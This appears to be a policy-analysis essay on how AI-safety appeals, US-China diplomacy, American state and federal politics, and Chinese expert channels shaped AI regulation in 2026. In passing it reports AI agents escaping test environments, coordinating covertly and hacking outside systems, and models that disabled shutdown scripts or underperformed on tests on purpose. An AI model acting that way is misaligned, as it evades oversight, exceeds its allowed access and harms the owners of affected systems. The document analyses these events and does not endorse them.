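Many people in the United States could use the foreign appeals at home. The red lines signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, and Scott Wiener, a California state senator who has written AI safety legislation. In March 2026, unions of teachers and actors, Christian leaders and parents' groups backed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on dangers from AI, came closest to using the foreign appeals. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' remarks at the UN on the institute's behalf but said the situation required practical solutions.

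These Americans can lobby Congress and speak to the press without going through Oslo or Bridgetown, so they need foreign allies less than Argentine or Soviet activists did. Some work for the companies they want governments to restrain, which gives them unusually good information but also makes people suspicious of them. On 14 September, after company heads had called for a slowdown, the digital rights group Fight for the Future said that nobody should trust the industry to regulate itself, but that people should take its warnings seriously (*Statement*, 2026).

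China's domestic link consists of prominent scientists and research institutes. Signatories of the red lines call include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University; Xue Lan, dean of the university's Schwarzman College; and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese developer Z.ai signed as organisations. The individual signatories may be able to advise officials, as Velikhov advised Gorbachev. But none of these organisations is an independent campaign group that could publicly denounce the government for ignoring the call.

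### How Washington and Beijing responded

The American government had declared its opposition to global governance of AI before the appeals of 2026. In February it signed the statement of an AI summit in Delhi, after refusing to sign the previous year's. But the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Free Malaysia Today (2026).

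President Trump repeated the rejection at the General Assembly on 22 September, the day after the leaders' call. He dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), and said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He presented limits on AI as an attack by outsiders, much as Chinese officials present criticism over Tibet. The next day Kratsios told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

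Xi was more welcoming in public. At the White House on 24 September, he urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). China had already called for human control of AI in its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two years before the red lines call.

The summit then produced an agreement. According to a White House fact sheet reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which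 reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. Berkowitz notes it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The best-supported result is the one Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported the next day, that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Bessent first referred to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", which would leave much more room for autonomous weapons. He was also giving one side's account in a television interview, and a published joint text would be much stronger evidence.

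The evidence for the "minimum guardrails" is weaker still. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders agreed to establish them but doesn't say what they are. Reuters mentions "other safeguards" in connection with military AI but doesn't use the phrase "minimum guardrails". The two reports also disagree about trade. BigGo Finance says the leaders agreed to maintain a tariff truce, whereas Reuters reported that a later meeting would probably settle its fate. Until a government publishes the terms, the agreement on guardrails is best treated as unconfirmed.

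Neither Trump nor Xi had changed his public position much by then. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control.

### Whether the appeals changed anything

Several events could have produced the September agreement without the appeals.

- In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The UN's scientific panel on AI published an account as the General Assembly opened.
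- Early in September a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could escape human control, which caused a furore (Digital Journal's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026)).
- On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to "pace the frontier" by coordinating a slowdown. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly supported him, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026).
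- On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

The leaders' call was partly a response to such events, as it mentions AI systems that had gained unauthorised access to real computers and warnings from scientists and executives. Guterres also said that the world could not ignore the concerns of people on the front lines of AI (Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026)). The incidents and company warnings therefore probably influenced both the appeals and the two governments. When a concession came shortly after an appeal, the incidents and warnings may have caused both.

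The timing counts against the leaders' call in particular as a cause. Bessent was already working on the incident channel with Chinese officials on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, before the call came out. Trump and Xi had also discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The military promise extends the 2024 Biden-Xi agreement on nuclear weapons, which predates all six appeals.

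The concessions don't match the demands well either. Campaigners wanted a multilateral agreement with verification and enforcement, and got a private channel between the United States and China. The channel resembles the leaders' request for shared incident reports, but other countries have no right to see what passes through it. Washington also didn't give up anything it had been defending. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the talks continued while Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Trump evidently objected less to discussing AI risks with China than to letting an international body set the rules.

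The appeals may still have had some influence. The red lines call came out a year before the September summit, and its Chinese signatories may have raised the same ideas in private. The many public appeals may also have made it embarrassing for Trump and Xi to meet without mentioning safety. Internal records could show this, but neither government has released any. On present evidence, incidents, company warnings and each side's fear of the other explain the bilateral steps better than the appeals do.

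The appeals had more success with everyone else, as the five stages of influence show.

| Stage | Position in early December 2026 | Probable effect of the appeals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agenda setting | Reached: frontier AI was a major subject at the UN | Considerable, though incidents helped |
| 2. Changed positions | Partly reached: many smaller states made new commitments, but Washington still rejects global control and Beijing already supported human control | Strong on smaller states, weak on the two powers |
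| 3. Changed procedures | Partly reached: the US-China dialogue and incident channel | Probably small |
| 4. Changed policy | One reported promise on military AI, and no agreed red lines or moratorium | None visible |
| 5. Changed behaviour | No slowdown by either government | None visible |

The first stage is easy to document. The Center on International Cooperation found that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's 2026 debate mentioned AI, while only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports a later UN count of 135 leaders who raised concerns. On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

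The appeals also reinforced one another. The Paris Call cites the leaders' call, and Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said that the Bridgetown summit had heeded it (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*). This is a sign of momentum among governments that already agree. But under the earlier model, twenty more signatures add little pressure if no signatory threatens a loss.

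### Rivals as each other's only lever

The United States and China have made a bilateral commitment on AI safety to each other, but neither has made one to a smaller state. One explanation is that each can offer the other something nobody else can. Washington would gain almost nothing if Norway promised to limit its frontier AI, but a Chinese promise would remove the main argument against American restraint, which is that China would take the lead.

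Saying that only the two powers can effectively influence each other would be an exaggeration. The commitments so far are small, and neither limits how capable AI may become. Smaller states could also make a larger deal easier by hosting talks or providing inspectors both sides trust. But they would be helping the two powers bargain, and couldn't force them to start.

Rivalry also makes it harder for either side to believe the other. China has far less computing power for AI than the United States, so Americans can interpret Xi's calls for restraint as an attempt to slow the United States while China catches up. Chinese officials have similar grounds for suspicion. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent praised the agreement on military AI but said that American laboratories had to keep their lead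 as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

The rivalry between the United States and China affects advocates inside each country. An American who demands a pause has to answer the widespread belief that it would benefit China, and Xi's support may make that harder. In the early Cold War, rivalry with the Soviet Union helped the campaign against segregation because reform made the United States more attractive to other countries. Many officials, however, see restraint on AI as a way of losing the competition.

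A limit that bound both countries would answer much of this objection if each could verify the other's compliance. Fortune (2026) reported in July on a letter calling for tools to verify an AI slowdown, and noted that some experts wanted a deal similar to nuclear arms control. Bessent described no way to verify the promise made in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with the tariff truce still unsettled.

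## How American advocates use domestic politics in place of foreign allies

The boomerang pattern starts when a government blocks its own citizens, but Americans who want limits on AI can lobby a state legislature, sue a company or vote against a member of Congress. Such efforts can produce results before the rest of the world acts, as when Congress stopped landmine exports five years before the treaty banning landmines. These advocates face the problem Risse described in open political systems, where it is easy to get a hearing but hard to assemble a majority. AI companies and their investors use the same channels and usually have more money.

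Domestic pressure has a clear advantage over foreign pressure because votes give advocates material leverage, and Washington cannot retaliate against voters with tariffs as it can against foreign governments. The industry can still exert some pressure of its own by funding campaigns against individual legislators.

### State laws

California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI, SB 1047, would have made developers take precautions against their largest models causing mass casualties or similar harm, and let the state sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after OpenAI, Meta and several investors opposed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same author, Scott Wiener. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It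 also protects employees who report dangers. Each violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed, at her request, to bring it closer to the California law and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million. From January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

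Both laws mainly require disclosure, so a developer that publishes a plan and follows it can still train as powerful a model as it likes. SB 53 had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. But the laws give advocates written commitments to hold companies to, which the red lines campaign still lacks.

### Attempts to override the states

Companies complain that fifty sets of state rules would be costly to follow. Since 2025 their allies in Washington have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws.

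| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | A ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, inside a budget bill | The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214; the Senate removed the ban by 99 to 1 |
| Late 2025 | A similar ban, inside the annual defence bill | Republican leaders dropped it |
| 11 December 2025 | An executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws and threatening some states' broadband funds | Issued, but an order cannot repeal a state law |
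| June 2026 | The draft Great American AI Act: a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, with federal audits | House Democrats objected within hours |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act: uniform national standards, with audits and incident reports | No House vote by mid-September |

The Senate's 99 to 1 vote was a clear defeat for the industry, but fear of frontier AI was only part of the reason. Republican governors and state attorneys general also wanted to keep their own laws, such as those protecting children online. The executive order had little immediate effect on New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

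The terms of the proposed federal override of state AI laws have improved for advocates. The 2025 ban offered almost nothing in return for the states' powers. Under the 2026 draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the override would last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. State laws probably helped bring this about by giving companies a reason to accept federal rules. One safety group still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

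### Rival bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte took from the larger draft, has become the main bipartisan bill on the most capable models. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the Act's requirements would depend on a developer's size and would include risk-management plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September.

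That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) argues that the bill's definitions would cover systems already in use. It also reports that Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The original bill has not become law, but supporters of audits can point to it to present their own demands as moderate.

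Anthropic privately circulated its own draft AI safety bill until Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic supports regulation more openly than its rivals do, but the episode shows that advocates take a risk when they rely on it as an ally.

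### Money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on elections but cannot coordinate that spending with candidates, fought over AI in the midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The company gave millions to a related nonprofit, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Much of the money on both sides therefore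 came from the AI industry.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his loss is weak evidence that voters disliked the RAISE Act. But the spending against him may have been partly a warning to other legislators. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes punishing those who write state AI rules as one of the industry's aims.

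The networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most the industry spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won the seat.

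Success rates can be misleading in this kind of contest. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that the cryptocurrency industry's main network, whose methods Leading the Future copied, backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, but its candidate was already likely to win 74 of those. About half of the network's $154.5 million went to losing candidates. White argues that such groups get much of their influence from politicians' fear of them, and Leading the Future's results have given politicians less reason to be afraid.

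### What voters wanted

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, interprets this as a vote against the technology industry. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, says AI did not seem to decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Hashim's reading has better support. Stan relays a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, so a candidate's party seems to have mattered more than which side of the AI debate spent money to support them.

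Polls show public support for AI regulation. According to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), most voters polled by Reuters in October wanted new rules and thought Congress and the administration were not taking AI's risks seriously enough. In a Gallup survey published in 2025, 80 per cent of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. But people can support regulation without caring enough about it to change their vote.

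The ballot measures are stronger evidence because voters decided on data centres separately from other issues. They rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures, according to Stan. Hashim quotes a warning from Goldman Sachs that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. If so, American towns and states could slow frontier AI in a way that no foreign government has tried.

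Most of these voters, however, were not trying to slow frontier AI. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) lists their main complaints as electricity bills, water use and noise. Companies can address the first by paying more. On 19 November the Senate voted 62 to 33 for the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would make large data centres cover their electricity costs and the grid upgrades they need. Its sponsors estimate that data centres would pay about $35 billion more towards transmission over ten years than under current policy. The House then passed the bill and sent it to Trump (CBS News, *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*). Congress thus acted on electricity prices before it acted on dangerous models. If the bill satisfies people living near data centres, it may even make the centres easier to build.

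The new Congress will have more votes for frontier AI rules, though perhaps not enough. The day after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might win 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass early in 2027, and thinks the scale of the defeat might lead Trump to sign it. AsiaOne reports that any such bill is unlikely to succeed while he is president, but that Democrats could attach it to a bill that Congress must pass every year. Haven warns that both parties have given in to the industry's money and access before.

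### Coalitions, insiders and lawsuits

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 tries to bridge the party divide. Its backers include the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, which is the largest American union federation, and Pause AI, which wants to stop frontier development. An alliance this broad is useful when a bill needs votes from both parties, but its members want different things. An actors' union may be content with protection against digital copies of its members, while Pause AI would consider that almost irrelevant.

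Employees have influence because AI companies need their skills and cannot easily accuse them of not understanding the technology. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement addressed to the US government. According to *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026), they blamed competition between companies and countries for holding back safety work, and asked the government to help "buy time to address emerging risks". They were describing a free-rider problem, since a company that slows down alone loses customers.

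The employees may have made it easier for Amodei to call for a slowdown two months later, in almost the same words, though the hacking incidents that summer had given him other reasons. Signing also applies much less pressure than refusing to work.

Whistleblowers have won some narrower changes. In May 2024 former OpenAI employees revealed that departing staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition within days, and California later included whistleblower protections in SB 53. But disclosure does not always come in time. On 29 September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

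Lawsuits have also changed how companies treat young users. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT soon after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company in August 2025. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations that November, while several families were suing it. Both companies also faced bad publicity and the threat of new laws, so the suits were probably not the only cause. Someone must already have been harmed before a lawsuit can go ahead, so lawsuits are a poor way to prevent a catastrophe. Trahan plans a bill to make clear that companies can be liable when their AI systems cause harm, which would at least increase the cost of taking risks.

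### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it legally binding.

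In early December the White House announced that the AI labs are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. Other pressures could also have produced it: the election was five weeks away, company heads had just asked for a slowdown, and 20 countries had called for mandatory testing eight days earlier. The call from other countries is the least likely cause, because Trump rejected international control of AI and the accord gives other countries no role. The safety failures are a better explanation, since they had embarrassed both the companies and the government and made some response hard to avoid.

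The form of the accord also suits both sides. The companies had already accepted outside testing in principle, and Trump could appear to act without writing mandatory rules. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Without private records, we cannot tell whether the White House would otherwise have done nothing or eventually supported a law.

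The accord is not legally binding, but a weak promise can still be useful to advocates. Soviet dissidents made good use of the Helsinki Final Act, which was not legally binding either. Because the accord has named signatories and dates, American journalists and members of Congress can ask in January who the auditors are and what they were allowed to see. Democratic committee chairs will be able to compel executives to answer.

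### The argument that China will win

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would let China take the lead. Even Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, shares the goal of staying ahead. He said his bill would keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance.

The argument's strength depends on what a law requires. A large company needs only a negligible share of its staff to publish a safety plan, and doing so barely delays a model. A pause would give Chinese developers time to catch up, because Congress can keep a Chinese model out of the American market but cannot stop a company in Hangzhou from training one.

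Advocates of a pause can partly answer this by pointing out that most of the world's AI supercomputing capacity is in the United States, so a law that bound only American companies would still cover most frontier development. Such a law might reduce the danger for a time without giving up the American lead. But the lead would shrink as the pause went on, and a long pause would need some agreement with Beijing. Domestic campaigns can push an American government to seek one, but their success would then depend partly on Chinese politics.

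### Whether foreign examples and money help

Foreign rules have probably made American ones easier to pass by lowering the cost of conceding, in the terms of the earlier model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The EU's AI Act then made similar commitments compulsory. A company already writing such a plan to comply with the EU act loses little by publishing one in California.

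Open foreign support is less helpful. If Americans react to foreign criticism over AI as they did over climate policy in Tingley and Tomz's experiment, it will persuade Republicans least, yet advocates would need Republican votes to override a veto. Trump's hostility to international control also gives Republican politicians a reason to avoid foreign allies.

Foreign money carries a similar risk. Federal law bars foreign nationals from spending on American elections, so neither super PAC network could legally use foreign money. Foreigners can pay for research and general campaigning, though, and some already have. The largest known gift to the Future of Life Institute came from Vitalik Buterin, the Russian-born Canadian who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Pause AI began in the Netherlands, and ControlAI, another backer of the declaration, began in Britain. Opponents can use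 these links to portray a domestic campaign as a foreign one. That would be harder if American teachers and churches spoke for the campaign in public, which is a good reason for them to do so.

American and foreign advocates also work together less than the boomerang pattern assumes. Pielemeier compared "Pacing the Frontier" with three other open letters from 2026, including one signed by 84 academics, organisations and experts, mostly from Africa, Asia and Latin America. The organisers worked independently, and few people signed more than one letter. The American employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked their own government for time, while the 84 signatories focused more on human rights and on countries with little capacity to regulate AI.

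## Ways to influence Chinese AI policy without independent civil society

China has no competitive elections, and the Communist Party would not tolerate public campaigns like those Americans run against their government's AI policy. Foreigners who want to influence Chinese AI policy therefore work mostly through scientists and advisers at state universities and institutes, much as American physicists once worked through the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov.

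### How China makes AI rules

The party decides what AI rules are for. It wants to control information, prevent unrest and make China the world leader in AI. Within those limits, experts can argue quite freely. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. An event such as the release of ChatGPT creates a problem for officials. Party ideology and Xi Jinping's priorities shape how they understand it. Scholars, journalists and companies propose solutions, and party and state agencies write the text. Ideas can also go back up the funnel, for example when an agency publishes a draft and scholars criticise it.

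Xi said in 2018 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, but as late as 2023 there was no sign that he was directing the details. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a party body that regulates the internet, writes most of the binding rules, often together with ministries. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry and supervises an influential think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, turns general duties into technical requirements.

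These agencies need outside expertise. When CAC officials first met companies to discuss their algorithms, they reportedly understood so little that the companies had to explain with metaphors.

### From draft to binding text

China finished its rules on deepfakes on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Officials decided that those rules did not suit chatbots, and in April 2023 the CAC published a draft regulation on generative AI. It required companies to ensure that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, and that their models' output was true. No developer could guarantee this for a model trained on millions of websites.

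Scholars and companies criticised the draft in workshops, articles and private lobbying. The CAC and six other agencies issued the final measures that July, and they took effect on 15 August. Companies had to take effective steps to improve their data instead of guaranteeing its truth. The measures gave development and safety equal weight, and exempted models that a developer did not offer to the public. In February 2024 TC260 added test criteria, including a requirement that a model refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it was not supposed to answer.

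The changes closely match the experts' criticism, so the experts very probably had some influence. But the government also wanted growth after its COVID-19 lockdowns, which gave it a reason to listen. The experts did not persuade it to relax political censorship. The exemption also matters for frontier AI, because a dangerous model could escape from a laboratory before its developer offers it to anyone.

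A later rule on companion chatbots followed a similar course. The CAC published a draft in December 2025 and the final text on 10 April 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that regulators narrowed several provisions but strengthened protections for children.

Expert drafts do not always become law. In June 2023 China's cabinet announced that it would start preparing a general AI law. Scholars have since written several drafts, including one from Nanjing University, but in late 2026 officials still described it as planned legislation.

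### What the expert dialogues have produced

Track II dialogues are talks between experts or former officials who do not formally represent their governments. The best known on frontier AI are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started in October 2023 with the Western computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* says the third meeting, in Venice in 2024, reached the most substantive consensus up to then.

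The fifth meeting took place in London in 2026. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), participants warned that within a year people with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They asked governments to protect critical infrastructure and strengthen safeguards on frontier models.

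Chinese scientists have also contributed to joint papers. Yao and Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, co-wrote a 2024 article in the journal *Science* warning of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the advisory panel of the first International AI Safety Report, an assessment of the evidence led by Bengio. Such work gives Chinese officials evidence that their own experts have accepted, though it is hard to show that they acted on it.

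The clearest product of these contacts is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, which China attended. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject, and several Chinese panellists said they would like an institute too. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role. CnAISDA debuted in Paris in February 2025, and its leaders described it as China's version of an AI safety institute.

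This influence is documented because the founders named their foreign model, though they copied only part of it. The British and American institutes test frontier models, whereas CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions that mainly serves to represent China abroad, although some members do their own testing. Singer and colleagues think the government supported the association largely because it wanted a place in international discussions. Singer convenes dialogues of this kind himself, so he has some interest in finding that they work, but this conclusion does not make them look especially effective.

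Other talks focus on military uses of AI and international security. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which has long held talks with American think tanks. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises four more meetings with European experts in 2024 and 2025. The American talks began well before Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. The talks may have made that agreement easier to reach, but both governments had obvious reasons of their own to want it.

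Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, connects many of these people. Ng, who explains Chinese policy to foreign researchers on its behalf in *AI Policy in China*, helped write the first International AI Safety Report. The company also tests Chinese and foreign models. According to headlines collected in its *AI Safety in China*, it reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Its main achievement so far is probably making each side better informed about the other. Much of what English-speaking readers know about Chinese AI safety comes from Concordia AI, which pays most attention to the officials and scientists who take the subject seriously.

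### Standards, company promises and foreign laws

Technical standards give foreigners a narrower way to influence policy, but one closer to binding rules. TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it in 2025 and 2026. The framework is non-binding guidance, but regulators can still use it to judge a company's conduct, as the legal scholar Wen Yuheng points out in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a repost of a Chinese broadcast interview.

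It also feeds into formal standards quickly. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that TC260 drafted, within four months, a plan for the standards needed to carry out the first framework. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by the following autumn.

Foreign experts can influence this work through published tests and the Chinese scientists who write the standards. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a new AI safety standards group. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that at the group's first meeting, Zhou called on members to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. The state is also building a safety benchmark for large models, though *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*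 (Chen, 2026) gives data leaks and false answers as examples of the concerns behind it.

Foreign pressure on Chinese companies has produced promises but little public proof that the companies keep them. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Seoul commitments in 2024. Others later joined a domestic pledge organised by an industry alliance. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) says that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. Chinese developers also have more immediate worries, since they can lose their business if a model generates politically sensitive text.

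Sheehan finds that Chinese regulators readily borrow ideas from foreign laws, whether they come from a "geopolitical friend or foe". Chinese analysts had hoped to learn from the EU's AI Act before China wrote its early algorithm rules, but the EU took too long, so China went first. A foreign law may therefore be most useful if it exists before Chinese officials start drafting.

### Tracing "loss of control" through Chinese documents

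Chinese texts on AI increasingly resemble those of Western safety researchers. Similar wording does not prove influence, because people in different countries can notice the same danger independently.

| Date | Text or event | Relevant content | Evidence of foreign influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Science ministry's ethical norms | AI should always be under human control | None shown, and two years before IDAIS |
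| July 2024 | Decision of a Communist Party plenum | An AI safety supervision and regulation system | Similar aim only |
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Preventing loss of control | Similar wording |
| February 2025 | Launch of CnAISDA | A counterpart to foreign safety institutes | Documented |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Humans keep the final decision; "circuit breakers" for emergencies | Similar wording |
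| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Models that resist shutdown or hide their abilities | Documented for some examples |

The 2021 norms are a reason not to give foreigners too much credit. Xue Lan chaired the advisory body that published them, so at least one of the main Chinese participants in IDAIS was already working on human control before the dialogues began.

The party's 2024 decision is also ambiguous. It placed AI safety among major public safety issues such as pandemics, but the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations. A senior official in Jiangsu province then called in the *People's Daily* for research on "frontier safety technology". Some officials were evidently reading the decision as permission to work on frontier risk, whether or not the party had intended that.

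The best evidence of foreign influence on policy wording is in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse on tests, and broke out of test environments into real systems. The shutdown example closely matches an experiment on OpenAI's models that Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, published in 2025. American companies disclosed similar break-outs in the summer of 2026. This influence probably came through published research and news, which Chinese experts could read without attending a dialogue.

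Another part of the framework has a Chinese source. In July 2026 Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and two months later TC260 repeated this list almost word for word. Anyone who could influence a speech by Xi could therefore influence many lower-level documents. Singer and colleagues took an earlier speech as a sign that the scientists behind CnAISDA might have this influence, but nobody outside the leadership knows who drafted that speech or what the drafters had read.

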